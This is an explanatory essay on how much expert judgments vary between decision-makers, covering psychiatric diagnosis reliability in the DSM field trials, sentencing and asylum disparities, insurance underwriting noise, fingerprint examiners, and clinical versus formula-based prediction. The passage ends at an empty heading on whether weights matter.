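Showing several readers the same AI suggestion should bring their answers closer together. In *Augmented interpretation of HER2, ER, and PR in breast cancer*, pathologists scored 201 breast cancers for HER2, a protein that helps determine which drugs will work. Without AI, they all gave the same score to only 49.3% of the tumors. Agreement rose when they used an AI analyzer.

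Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. Suppose two readers each answer 80% of yes-or-no cases correctly and make their errors independently. They will agree on 68% of cases. If both adopt an AI's answers on the same half of the cases, and the AI is also right 80% of the time, their agreement rises to 84%, but each is still right only 80% of the time. Some of the new agreement consists of errors both copied from the AI.

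Doctors may also use good advice badly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although information about the patient's background did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own impressions, even though both can rest on the same features of the image.

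Another approach is to let the AI decide the clearest cases by itself. In one scenario in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, the AI clears the 55% of cancer-free women with the lowest scores and sends the 5% with the highest scores for tests. Radiologists decide the remaining 40%, along with any women with cancer whose scores fall in the same range, so they can disagree only about these intermediate cases. If the AI is much more accurate than the radiologists, the combination can do much better than radiologists alone, but it may do no better than the AI alone.

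## How often do two psychiatrists give the same patient the same diagnosis?

No biopsy or blood test shows whether someone has major depression or schizophrenia, so psychiatrists rely mainly on what patients say and how they behave. A patient may mention a sleepless month to one interviewer and forget it with another, or may feel better by the second interview. So two psychiatrists can disagree even if they would have interpreted the same answers the same way.

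Committees also decide what counts as a disorder. The American Psychiatric Association publishes its definitions in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). In *Robert Spitzer's legacy*, Tyrer (2018) recalls joking in a lecture that borderline personality disorder had entered the third edition only on the chairman's casting vote. Spitzer, who had led that edition, called out "Don't you believe in democracy?" from the audience.

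### How explicit criteria came about

*The Development of the Feighner Criteria*, a history of an early set of diagnostic rules, describes agreement in the first studies, from 1949 on, as hardly better than chance. At least one study, *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Beck and colleagues, 1962), found higher agreement. Pairs of psychiatrists independently examined 153 patients and agreed on the specific diagnosis for 54% of them. When both were certain, they agreed 81% of the time.

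Beck and colleagues suspected that the psychiatrists agreed more than this suggests, because their ratings of depth of depression on a four-point scale were within one point of each other 99% of the time. But that is a lenient test, because two people choosing ratings at random would be within one point 62.5% of the time.

The US–UK diagnostic project then showed that diagnoses could differ by country. American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who diagnosed mood disorders more often. To find out whether the patients or the psychiatrists differed, Kendell and colleagues (1971) showed videotaped interviews with eight patients to large audiences of psychiatrists in both countries. For some patients, the two countries' audiences disagreed sharply. The Americans' concept of schizophrenia included much of what the British called depression, mania,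 neurosis or personality disorder. A reliability study within either country could have missed this, because psychiatrists there shared the same concept.

The project also showed that a standardized interview and shared criteria could minimize the differences, according to *The psychiatric interview*. The manual's third edition, DSM-III (1980), accordingly gave explicit criteria for each disorder. For example, the fifth edition lists 11 symptoms of alcohol use disorder. A patient with two or three has a mild disorder, four or five a moderate one, and six or more a severe one.

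In the *DSM-III field trials* (1979), clinicians assessed 281 adults. For the main group of disorders, which excludes personality disorders, kappa was 0.78 when both clinicians attended the same interview and 0.66 when they interviewed the patient separately. Part of that difference probably arose because some patients told the two clinicians different things.

### The DSM-5 field trials

Before publishing DSM-5 in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association tested draft criteria at 11 academic centers in the United States and Canada. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes the design. Two randomly assigned clinicians interviewed each patient, the second between four hours and two weeks after the first. Neither clinician had met the patient before or knew the earlier diagnoses or the other's conclusions. Of the 2,246 patients who had a first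 interview, more than 86% had a second.

The 279 clinicians included psychologists, social workers, counselors and nurses as well as psychiatrists. After about four hours of training, they interviewed patients as usual, then filled in a computerized symptom checklist. The researchers did not exclude patients who had several disorders or an unclear clinical picture. They oversampled patients likely to have the disorders being studied, but weighted the results to match each clinic's real population. Unlike the overall figures from the biopsy studies, the kappas are therefore not distorted by an artificial surplus of hard cases.

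Regier and colleagues report the results in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013). The table shows ten of the 23 diagnoses for which they had enough patients.

| Diagnosis | Kappa, centers combined | 95% confidence interval | Kappa at each center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.66, 0.72 |
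| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.66 | 0.34, 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Major depressive disorder (adults) | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27, 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | 0.20 |
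| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | −0.04, 0.19 |

The median kappa for all 23 diagnoses was 0.46. In this design, kappa also equals the probability that the second clinician makes a diagnosis when the first did, minus the probability when the first did not. At the Houston center, when one clinician diagnosed PTSD, the other did too about 82% of the time, compared with 13% when the first had not. For major depression the figures were 52% and 27%, even though the same pool of clinicians assessed the same patients.

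The Houston data include a third opinion, the diagnosis that clinic staff had recorded for each patient before the study. Neither interviewer diagnosed major depression in 29 of the 57 patients who were sampled because the staff had diagnosed it. Some of the 29 may have improved in the meantime.

Agreement also varied between centers that used the same criteria. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, although the disorder was about equally common at both. The Mayo Clinic recruited partly from a specialized mood clinic, while San Antonio recruited from general psychiatry and veterans' services. The high kappa for PTSD comes from two centers that treat many veterans, where about half the patients already had that diagnosis. Clinicians who rarely see PTSD might agree less.

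### Why depression did so badly

Regier and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to patients who meet the criteria for several disorders at once. Suppose a veteran has nightmares, drinks heavily, worries constantly and has lost interest in everything. One clinician may diagnose PTSD, alcohol use disorder, generalized anxiety and major depression, while another decides that PTSD explains all of it, so they disagree on three of the four diagnoses. In Houston, most patients with any of these four disorders had more than one.

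The definition of depression is also broad. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, notes that it covers both gravely disabled patients and many people who never seek treatment. Changes in symptoms between interviews seem to explain only part of the disagreement. The editorial reports an intraclass correlation above 0.6 when adult patients rated their own depression at both visits. If the ratings follow a bell curve, splitting them at the midpoint into "depressed" and "not depressed" would give a kappa of about 0.41, well above the clinicians' 0.28. But patients may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent.

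In a written case, the patient's answers can't change from one doctor to the next. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, gave 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries up to two of nine written cases each and asked them to choose a diagnosis from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is on the same scale as kappa but allows for many raters, was 0.48.

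Agreement with the reference diagnosis varied widely between cases. For the case of depression, which came from an official casebook, 88% of doctors gave the reference diagnosis, and 94% did for bipolar disorder, but only 37% to 54% did for the three cases of schizophrenia. So doctors can recognize a textbook case of depression, and the kappa in the field trials was probably low in large part because many patients don't resemble the textbook. Every doctor read the same text, so the disagreement about schizophrenia can't be due to patients giving different answers. Doctors who didn't diagnose schizophrenia often chose obsessive-compulsive disorder, personality disorder or bipolar disorder. However, the reference diagnoses came from a small group of psychiatrists, so the figures for schizophrenia don't prove that the doctors who disagreed were wrong.

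### The dispute over standards

In January 2012, before the results of the DSM-5 trials came out, their chief methodologist, Helena Kraemer, and several colleagues published an article on how much agreement to expect. They called kappas of 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable, and wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous". They argued that psychiatry should not have to meet a higher standard than the rest of medicine, and cited studies in which doctors repeated physical examinations. Kappas in those studies ranged from 0.36 to 0.60 for detecting anemia by looking at the lining of the eyelid, and from 0.07 to 0.26 for pelvic examinations.

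Spitzer, Williams and Endicott replied in a letter, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2012), that the DSM-III trials had reached a kappa of 0.66 with separate interviews in ordinary practice, so anything below 0.6 was a cause for concern. Psychiatric researchers had long considered a kappa below 0.4 poor. Spitzer and his colleagues also pointed out that one of Kraemer's medical benchmarks, a study of children's skin infections, had described its kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 as "poor".

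They are right that the medical examples don't establish a standard, since the examples show only that weak agreement is common in medicine, not that it is good enough to base treatment on. Low prevalence might excuse such a result for a rare disorder, but not for major depression, which clinicians diagnosed in 19% to 37% of patients at the four centers. Binge eating disorder had a kappa of 0.56 even though clinicians diagnosed it in only 5% of patients at its center.

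But the 0.66 is also a poor benchmark. It measures agreement on broad classes of disorder, so two clinicians who chose different disorders from the same class counted as agreeing. Clinicians in the DSM-III trials could choose which patients to evaluate, and the organizers trusted them to keep their two assessments independent. Many individual diagnoses had fewer than six patients. The DSM-III also ranked disorders, so a diagnosis of major depression, for example, could rule out a separate diagnosis of generalized anxiety. Later editions dropped many of these exclusions, which gave clinicians more diagnoses to disagree about. These differences would tend to raise the older figure or make it less certain, but we can't tell from the trials how much each contributed.

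Comparison with the 1990s trials for the fourth edition gives clearer evidence that a trial's design affects its results. The criteria for major depression had not changed since then, and Regier and colleagues found that using the old criteria for generalized anxiety made little difference to its kappa. New wording therefore can't explain why agreement on both disorders was lower than before. The earlier researchers had selected their patients carefully and trained the clinicians to conduct the interviews, and in many cases two clinicians rated the same videotape. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, and Kraemer conclude in *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials* that the new results reflect ordinary practice more accurately.

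That is a good defense of the trials but not of the diagnoses. If the low figures are realistic, patients with depression have been getting unreliable diagnoses, and the better results of earlier trials were misleading. The editorial estimates that two thirds of patients in a general psychiatric practice would receive a reliable main diagnosis at the first visit. But it counts the diagnosis of alcohol use disorder, which had a kappa of 0.40, as reliable. In Houston, when one clinician diagnosed that disorder, the other agreed only about 57% of the time.

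### What a standardized interview adds

In a standardized diagnostic interview, the interviewer asks set questions and follows rules for turning the answers into a diagnosis. This should reduce disagreement caused by clinicians asking different questions. Xie and colleagues pooled 46 studies in which a total of 8,146 participants went through such an interview twice. HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026) reports an overall kappa of 0.69, with 0.72 for substance use disorders and 0.65 for other mental disorders. Among the other mental disorders, kappa ranged from 0.55 for psychoses other than mood disorders to 0.74 for bipolar disorders.

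These figures are higher than those from the DSM-5 trials, where kappa was 0.46 for schizophrenia and 0.56 for bipolar I disorder. Structured interviews probably explain some of the difference, but the studies involved different patients and their results varied widely. Interviewers still disagree a good deal when the questions are fixed. If 20% of patients have a disorder and kappa is 0.65, a second interview will confirm only 72% of the diagnoses from the first. Laura Duncan, the meta-analysis's senior author, said that structured interviews work better for conditions with clear behaviors or timelines than for those that depend on personal experience and interpretation. Kappa for opioid use disorders, for example, was 0.81.

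Standardized interviews often lead to different diagnoses from ordinary interviews, not just more consistent ones. Rocha Neto, Moreira and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair in Schizophrenia*, found only fair agreement between the two methods for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. *The psychiatric interview* argues that structure has a drawback, because psychiatrists came to treat the official criteria as the list of symptoms that count and largely forgot the signs it left out.

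### Agreement on a category that may not be valid

A diagnosis is valid if it picks out people who have the same condition. To test this, psychiatrists check whether the patients' illnesses run in families, follow a similar course and respond to the same treatment. According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* (2025), the committee behind the DSM-III knew that its categories needed such evidence but had too little of it. The committee concentrated first on agreement between psychiatrists and hoped that validation would follow. Decades later, *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology* quotes the first page of a leading psychiatry textbook: "there is little reason to believe that these categories are valid."

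Regier and colleagues use fever to show how a category can be reliable without being valid. Two doctors with thermometers will agree almost perfectly on who has a fever, but their patients may have influenza, malaria or an infected wound, which need different treatments. Psychiatric criteria can also group different conditions together. A diagnosis of mild alcohol use disorder requires only two of 11 symptoms, so two people with the diagnosis may have no symptoms in common.

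Criteria can also exclude people who have the disorder. A committee could probably raise agreement on depression by requiring weight loss, which clinicians can check on a scale, but people who were just as ill and hadn't lost weight would then go undiagnosed.

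## How much do sentences, asylum rulings and insurance quotes depend on who decides?

Criminal law usually gives judges a range of permissible punishments, and no later event shows which sentence was right. Researchers therefore can't measure a judge's accuracy, but they can ask whether another judge would have imposed a similar sentence in the same case.

### Fifty judges and the same files

*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes an experiment in which the federal trial judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont tested how much their own sentences depended on which judge decided. Over six weeks, 50 judges each received up to 30 presentence reports, which are probation officers' files on a defendant's crime, record and background, and gave a sentence for each. The first 20 were real reports with the names changed, chosen to represent the courts' ordinary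 work. The table shows the prison terms for six of these 20, leaving out fines.

| Offense | Most severe | Harshest quarter gave at least | Median | Most lenient quarter gave at most | Most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion or racketeering | 20 years | 15 years | 10 years | 8 years | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years | 15 years | 10 years | 7½ years | 5 years |
| Selling narcotics | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years | 3 years | 1 year |
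| Income tax offense | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |
| Possessing narcotics | 2 years | 18 months | 1 year | 6 months | Probation |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years | 6 months | Probation | Probation | Probation |

In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the defendant should go to prison. Even without the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each case, they disagreed in 12. Parole would have narrowed the gaps in time served. In the extortion case, the minimum time before parole ranged from one year to six years and eight months.

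Partridge and Eldridge warn that the range of 5 to 18 years describes one robbery, not bank robbery in general. But *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021), a review of the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, gives it as the range for bank robbers. The review also uses how differently judges sentence bank robbers as an example of level noise, which is variation in judges' overall harshness.

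Judges' overall harshness explains little of the disagreement in this study. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges from most to least severe in each of 13 cases. Only two were consistently severe and only one was consistently lenient, whereas each judge's rank would have stayed about the same if they differed only in overall harshness. Of the 29 judges whose average rank was near the middle, 26 were among the ten most severe in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. The published averages imply that overall harshness accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in rank.

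The rest is pattern noise (different responses to particular kinds of case) or occasion noise (inconsistency from one day to the next). Partridge and Eldridge stress that each judge may have had a rational and consistent approach, but their data can't confirm this because no judge sentenced the same defendant twice.

Partridge and Eldridge also looked for facts that divide judges. For the last ten files, half the judges received a version that differed in one respect, such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty. The judges disagreed about how to treat some of these facts. For example, 43 judges were asked whether they would have sentenced a heroin dealer differently if the dealer had been an addict. Fifteen would have kept the same sentence, five would have reduced it, one would have increased it, and twelve would have sent the dealer for observation first. Settling such disagreements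 would have done little to narrow the range of sentences.

Location and experience didn't explain much of the disagreement either. Judges in the same district disagreed widely, and the 32 who had served for more than five years agreed with each other no more than the newer ones did. Judges in the Eastern District of New York normally consulted two colleagues before each sentence. They still disagreed widely when they sentenced alone for the experiment, so years of consultation had not given them a common approach.

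The experiment may not reflect real sentencing, because the judges never met the defendants and nobody went to prison. Partridge and Eldridge argue that meeting the defendants would change individual sentences but probably not how much the judges disagreed, since a defendant who made a good impression might get a lower sentence from every judge. They are more concerned that the sentences had no consequences. A few judges gave unlawful sentences, which suggests that they took less care than usual. But experienced judges disagreed just as much about familiar kinds of case, where carelessness should matter least. The experiment also removed one source of disagreement by giving every judge the same report. In practice, different probation officers may describe similar defendants differently.

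### A Polish exam with careers at stake

The objection is stronger against studies that use short written cases (vignettes). A judge who spends five minutes on a few paragraphs about an invented crime may answer carelessly, and carelessness would look like noise. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, avoided this problem by using an exam for early-career judges in Poland that affected their career prospects. Each of the 232 candidates had six and a half hours to sentence a defendant based on a court file of over 100 pages and to justify the sentence at length.

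The Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, reports that 54% of the candidates gave a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% an unsuspended prison sentence and 5% a fine. At those rates, two candidates picked at random would choose different kinds of punishment about 61% of the time. Candidates who chose the same kind often disagreed about the amount. Prison terms ran from a few months to several years, and the largest fines were many times the smallest.

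These differences can't easily be explained by inattention, lack of detail or variation between cases, which complicates any comparison of real sentences. The candidates were also at a similar stage in their careers, so the differences don't come from mixing novices with veterans.

Experienced judges might agree more than exam candidates do, although the Second Circuit study gives little reason to expect it. Candidates are also graded on how well they argue, so some may have chosen the punishment that was easiest to defend in writing. Because everyone sentenced one defendant once, we can't tell from the exam whether the harsher candidates would be harsh in other cases, or would even give the same sentence again. A defendant on the border between prison and community service would also divide judges more than most defendants do.

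### Asylum cases assigned by lot

Decisions in real cases have consequences, but no two cases are identical, which makes judges hard to compare. Where a court assigns cases at random, each judge should receive about the same mix of strong and weak cases, so researchers can compare judges' average decisions.

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) used this method on American asylum cases. An asylum applicant has to show a well-founded fear of persecution at home, and the immigration judge decides whether the applicant's story is true and meets the legal test. The table compares judges who sat in the same court between 2000 and 2004 and heard applicants of the same nationality.

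| Court and applicants | Lowest share granted by any judge | Court average | Highest share granted by any judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 30% | 88% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 67% | 96% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 52% | 84% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% |

Chance differences in the cases each judge received can't explain gaps this wide. The two Los Angeles judges decided 117 and 118 Chinese cases. With that many cases and a court average of 36%, chance alone would seldom put a judge below 27% or above 45%. Assignment wasn't perfectly random, since court administrators moved some cases by hand to even out workloads and reopened cases usually went back to the original judge. But these exceptions could explain the results only if they separated strong cases from weak ones almost completely.

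The gap between two judges' grant rates also gives a minimum for how often they would disagree on the same cases. If the two Miami judges had heard the same 100 Colombians, one would have granted asylum to about 5 and the other to about 88, so they would have disagreed on at least about 83. They could have disagreed on more, because grant rates don't show whether judges choose the same people. If two judges each granted half of the same cases, they could disagree on every case and still have identical grant rates.

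A judge who is severe in some cases and lenient in others can have an ordinary average, so average sentences can look much more consistent than sentences for a single defendant. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues cite a difference of only about 17%, or five months, between federal judges' sentences in 1986–87, before sentencing guidelines took effect. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes research finding that judges who are stricter on average are often not stricter in a particular case.

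Large disparities are not inevitable. Before a case reaches court, an asylum officer in a regional office usually decides whether to grant asylum. Two of these offices approved similar shares of applicants from countries with many successful claims, 35% and 38%. In the first, 6% of officers had approval rates more than 50% above or below the office's average, compared with 35% of officers in the second. One office was fairly consistent about Chinese applicants, but its officers' approval rates for Indian applicants ranged from 3% to 88%. Combining all nationalities would have hidden most of that disagreement.

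Differences between judges are partly related to their backgrounds. Female immigration judges granted asylum in 53.8% of cases and male judges in 37.3%, and the difference remained after Ramji-Nogales and colleagues controlled for other factors. Among asylum officers, however, men granted asylum slightly more often than women (44% versus 41%).

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues acknowledge that a judge far from the average isn't necessarily wrong. A lenient judge may be deciding correctly in a court where most colleagues are too strict. Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports that the immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky cautioned against drastic remedies for such variation.

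Later studies also found large differences between judges. Raman, Vera and Manna (2022), in *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, cite a 2016 government review that found such differences even after allowing for the court and the type of case. They also analyzed nearly six million proceedings themselves and concluded that the political climate and the individual judge together matter more than the merits of the case. That conclusion is too strong, because their data contain no information about the merits.

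TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that, over the six years to August 2025, individual judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. TRAC, a nonprofit that analyzes government data, doesn't adjust these figures for applicants' nationality. Judges who served in different years also worked under different conditions, since the national grant rate fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% a year later.

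TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges were denying 94% of asylum cases by June 2026. Since late 2024, 279 judges, 38% of the earlier bench, had been dismissed or had resigned. But turnover doesn't explain the whole rise. Of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021–2026, three quarters had raised their denial rates by the end, typically by 28 percentage points. In *It's Nearly Impossible to Get Asylum in Chicago Immigration Court*, Fitzpatrick, Cardona-Maguigad and Chen describe judges as under pressure to deny claims.

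If two judges each deny asylum in 94% of the same cases, they must agree on at least 88% of them, even if they grant asylum to completely different people. Greater agreement at such high denial rates is therefore not evidence that judges have become better at recognizing refugees.

### The insurance audit

An insurance customer's premium can also depend on chance when the company assigns the case to whichever employee is free. In the audit by Kahneman and colleagues, about 50 underwriters, who set premiums, priced the same realistic cases of insuring financial firms against fraud. Kahneman explained in a 2018 interview, reproduced on the blog Conversable Economist, that they measured disagreement by dividing the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums by the average of the two. If one asks $7,250 and the other $12,750, the difference is $5,500 and the average is $10,000,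 so the result is 55%.

The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters, who estimate payouts, according to strategy+business. Kahneman said that the firm's executives had expected about 10%, which was also the median answer from 828 executives in various industries. A 10% difference would put the higher premium about 11% above the lower one, while a 55% difference puts it 76% above.

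These figures are hard to check. In the interview, before the book came out, Kahneman gave 50% for underwriters and about 58% for claims staff. Neither the interview nor the review gives the individual estimates or the number of cases, so readers can't tell whether some underwriters quoted high premiums in every case or whether different underwriters quoted high premiums in different cases.

A difference of 55% doesn't show that the underwriters were "absolutely wasting their time", as Kahneman concluded. It measures how much they disagreed about the same case, but the value of their judgment also depends on how much the cases differ. Suppose premiums followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and two thirds of the cases called for between a third of the typical premium and three times it. The intraclass correlation for a single underwriter would then be nearly 0.8 on that scale. The underwriters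 would be telling large risks from small ones quite well, even though the same customer could get very different prices from different underwriters.

Those differences can still cost a company a lot of money. The errors don't cancel out, because the company loses customers when it sets premiums too high and loses money when it sets them too low. One senior executive estimated the annual cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

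Kahneman also expected that averaging quotes from 12 underwriters would eliminate the noise. If their errors are independent, averaging divides the noise by the square root of 12, or about 3.5. Two such averages would still typically differ by about 16%, more than the executives had expected from two individual underwriters. Reducing the difference to 10% would take about 30 underwriters per average.

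### Do judges refuse parole because they are hungry?

The best-known evidence of occasion noise in court comes from Israeli parole boards. In 2011, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso published an analysis of 1,112 rulings. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the judges took a break to eat. Other researchers have cited the study well over a thousand times. Kahneman, who had edited it for the journal, was still telling interviewers in 2018 that having or missing lunch affects judges.

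The comparison works only if the cases heard just before a break resemble those heard just after it. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard found that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

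The timing of breaks could also produce the pattern. Favorable rulings took about seven minutes on average and unfavorable ones about five. A judge who sees that the next case will take a long time may decide to eat first. The last case before a break will then tend to be short, and short cases usually end in refusal, even if the judge is no stricter than before. The psychologist Andreas Glöckner used simulations to show that this kind of planning could account for part of the decline.

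The size of the effect is a reason to doubt it. A fall from 65% to nearly zero is almost as large as the gap between the most lenient and harshest asylum judges in some courthouses. The psychologist Daniël Lakens has argued that if hunger affected decisions this strongly, everyone would notice the effects every day before lunch. Differences between the cases more plausibly explain most of the decline.

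Nogacki accepts in *The Myth of the Hungry Judge* that hunger or fatigue may still have a smaller influence. Nogacki also cites a warning by the legal scholar Konstantin Chatziathanasiou that exaggerated findings like this one can damage trust in courts and lend doubtful support to using AI in legal decisions.

### Fingerprint examiners

Researchers have directly tested fingerprint examiners for occasion noise. Each comparison has a right answer, because two prints either come from the same finger or don't. The strategy+business review reports that examiners sometimes change their opinions when they see the same prints again, but not how often.

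Bradford Ulery and colleagues measured this in two studies. In the first, published in 2011, 169 American examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints whose source the researchers knew. The examiners wrongly declared a match 0.1% of the time when the prints came from different fingers, and wrongly ruled one out 7.5% of the time when the prints came from the same finger. They set a high threshold for declaring a match, which makes sense because a false match could help convict an innocent person.

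About seven months later, 72 of the examiners compared 25 pairs again. They repeated 89% of their matches and 90% of their exclusions. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive" rather than to the opposite answer. These examiners had volunteered and knew they were being tested, so their error rates in real investigations may differ.

Examiners' inconsistency makes a second opinion useful. No examiner repeated a false match in the retest, and in the first study, other examiners who independently compared the same prints did not make the same false matches. So a second examiner who didn't know the first one's conclusion would have caught these errors.

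## Do experts predict better than simple formulas?

Researchers can check experts' predictions against what happened, such as whether a prisoner released by a parole board committed another crime. They can also check whether a formula would have predicted better from the same file. The psychologist Paul Meehl collected such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book that angered many clinicians.

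### Meehl's question

Meehl asked whether experts or formulas predict more accurately when both have the same information and there are only a few possible outcomes. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. Clinical judgment means combining the information in one's head, based on experience, whether the expert is a psychiatrist or a loan officer. Mechanical prediction means combining it by a fixed rule. The rule can include an expert's impressions, so a formula can use an interviewer's 1-to-5 rating of a prisoner's hostility as well as the prisoner's age.

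The earliest study he found was by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. As Recht (2025) describes in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Burgess listed 21 factors, such as whether the prisoner had held a job and whether he was a repeat offender, gave one point for each favorable factor, and added up the points. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

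Burgess also compared his score with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. He counted a score of ten or more as a prediction that a man would comply with his parole.

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

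The score did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both kinds of prediction, although some of the margins were tiny. It also classified every man, while the psychiatrists could call a case uncertain, which should have helped them. Still, about half of the men with low scores did not violate their parole.

### What the reviews found

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. The formula was clearly more accurate in 46% of the studies, the clinician was clearly more accurate in 6%, and the two were about even in 48%. A method counted as clearly more accurate if its share of correct predictions was about 9 or 10 percentage points higher (some later accounts wrongly say five). Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found a similar pattern across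 48 predictions in counseling psychology, where the formula did better on 52%, the clinician did better on 10%, and the two were about even on 38%.

Formulas rarely predict worse than experts, but they often predict only about as well. Even then, it can make sense to use the formula, because it costs less than an expert's time and always gives the same answer to the same case.

### How a formula can beat the expert it copies

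Psychologists explain these results with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. Suppose an admissions officer predicts students' grades from three cues: test scores, school grades and letters of recommendation. A researcher can find the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the students' actual grades, and also the weighted sum that best reproduces the officer's predictions. The lens model equation then breaks down the officer's accuracy, meaning the correlation between predictions and outcomes:

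accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- G is the match between the officer's weights and the best weights, measured as the correlation between the two weighted sums.
- Rₑ is predictability, the correlation between the best weighted sum and the actual grades.
- Rₛ is consistency, the correlation between the officer's predictions and the weighted sum that reproduces them.
- C is unmodeled knowledge. It is positive if the officer knows something useful that a weighted sum of the cues misses.

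If G is 0.9, Rₑ is 0.7, Rₛ is 0.75 and C is zero, the officer's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.47. A weighted sum fitted to the officer's own predictions has the same slightly wrong weights but applies them the same way every time, so its consistency is 1 and its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. It can be built without knowing any student's actual grades. With the best weights, accuracy would be 0.70.

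The officer can still predict better than the formula if the officer knows enough that the formula leaves out. With these numbers, C would have to be above one third to make up for the inconsistency.

Consistency in this equation falls if the officer gives different answers to the same file, but also if the officer faithfully follows a rule more complicated than a weighted sum. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, points out that for many kinds of clinical decision, a weighted sum predicts judges' answers about as well as the judges' own reliability allows. This suggests that most of the lost consistency comes from judges giving different answers to the same case.

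Goldberg tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients, rating 861 patients from only 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores, so the task seemed poorly suited to a weighted sum.

| Who or what made the prediction | Correlation with the patients' diagnoses |
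|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula copying a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Three scores added, two subtracted | 0.44 |

The copies did better than 25 of the 29 psychologists they were modeled on. When Goldberg built each copy from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it still did better than its psychologist in 72% of the comparisons.

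But the improvement from 0.28 to 0.31 is small because a copy keeps the psychologist's wrong weights, which reduced accuracy about twice as much as inconsistency did. The best weighted sum of the 11 scores reached 0.46. In the lens model, the typical psychologist's weights matched the best ones only moderately (G was 0.68), which lowers accuracy to 0.31. Inconsistency (Rₛ was 0.77) lowers it to 0.24, and a little unmodeled knowledge raises it to about 0.28.

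Goldberg quotes an earlier warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about which information matters, a formula that copies their judgments will reproduce the error. The same applies to reward models, which AI developers train to predict human ratings.

Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings worked better than using a formula to copy a typical psychologist. Using a formula to copy the average brought no further gain, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. But averaging requires every psychologist to rate every patient.

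### Do the weights matter?

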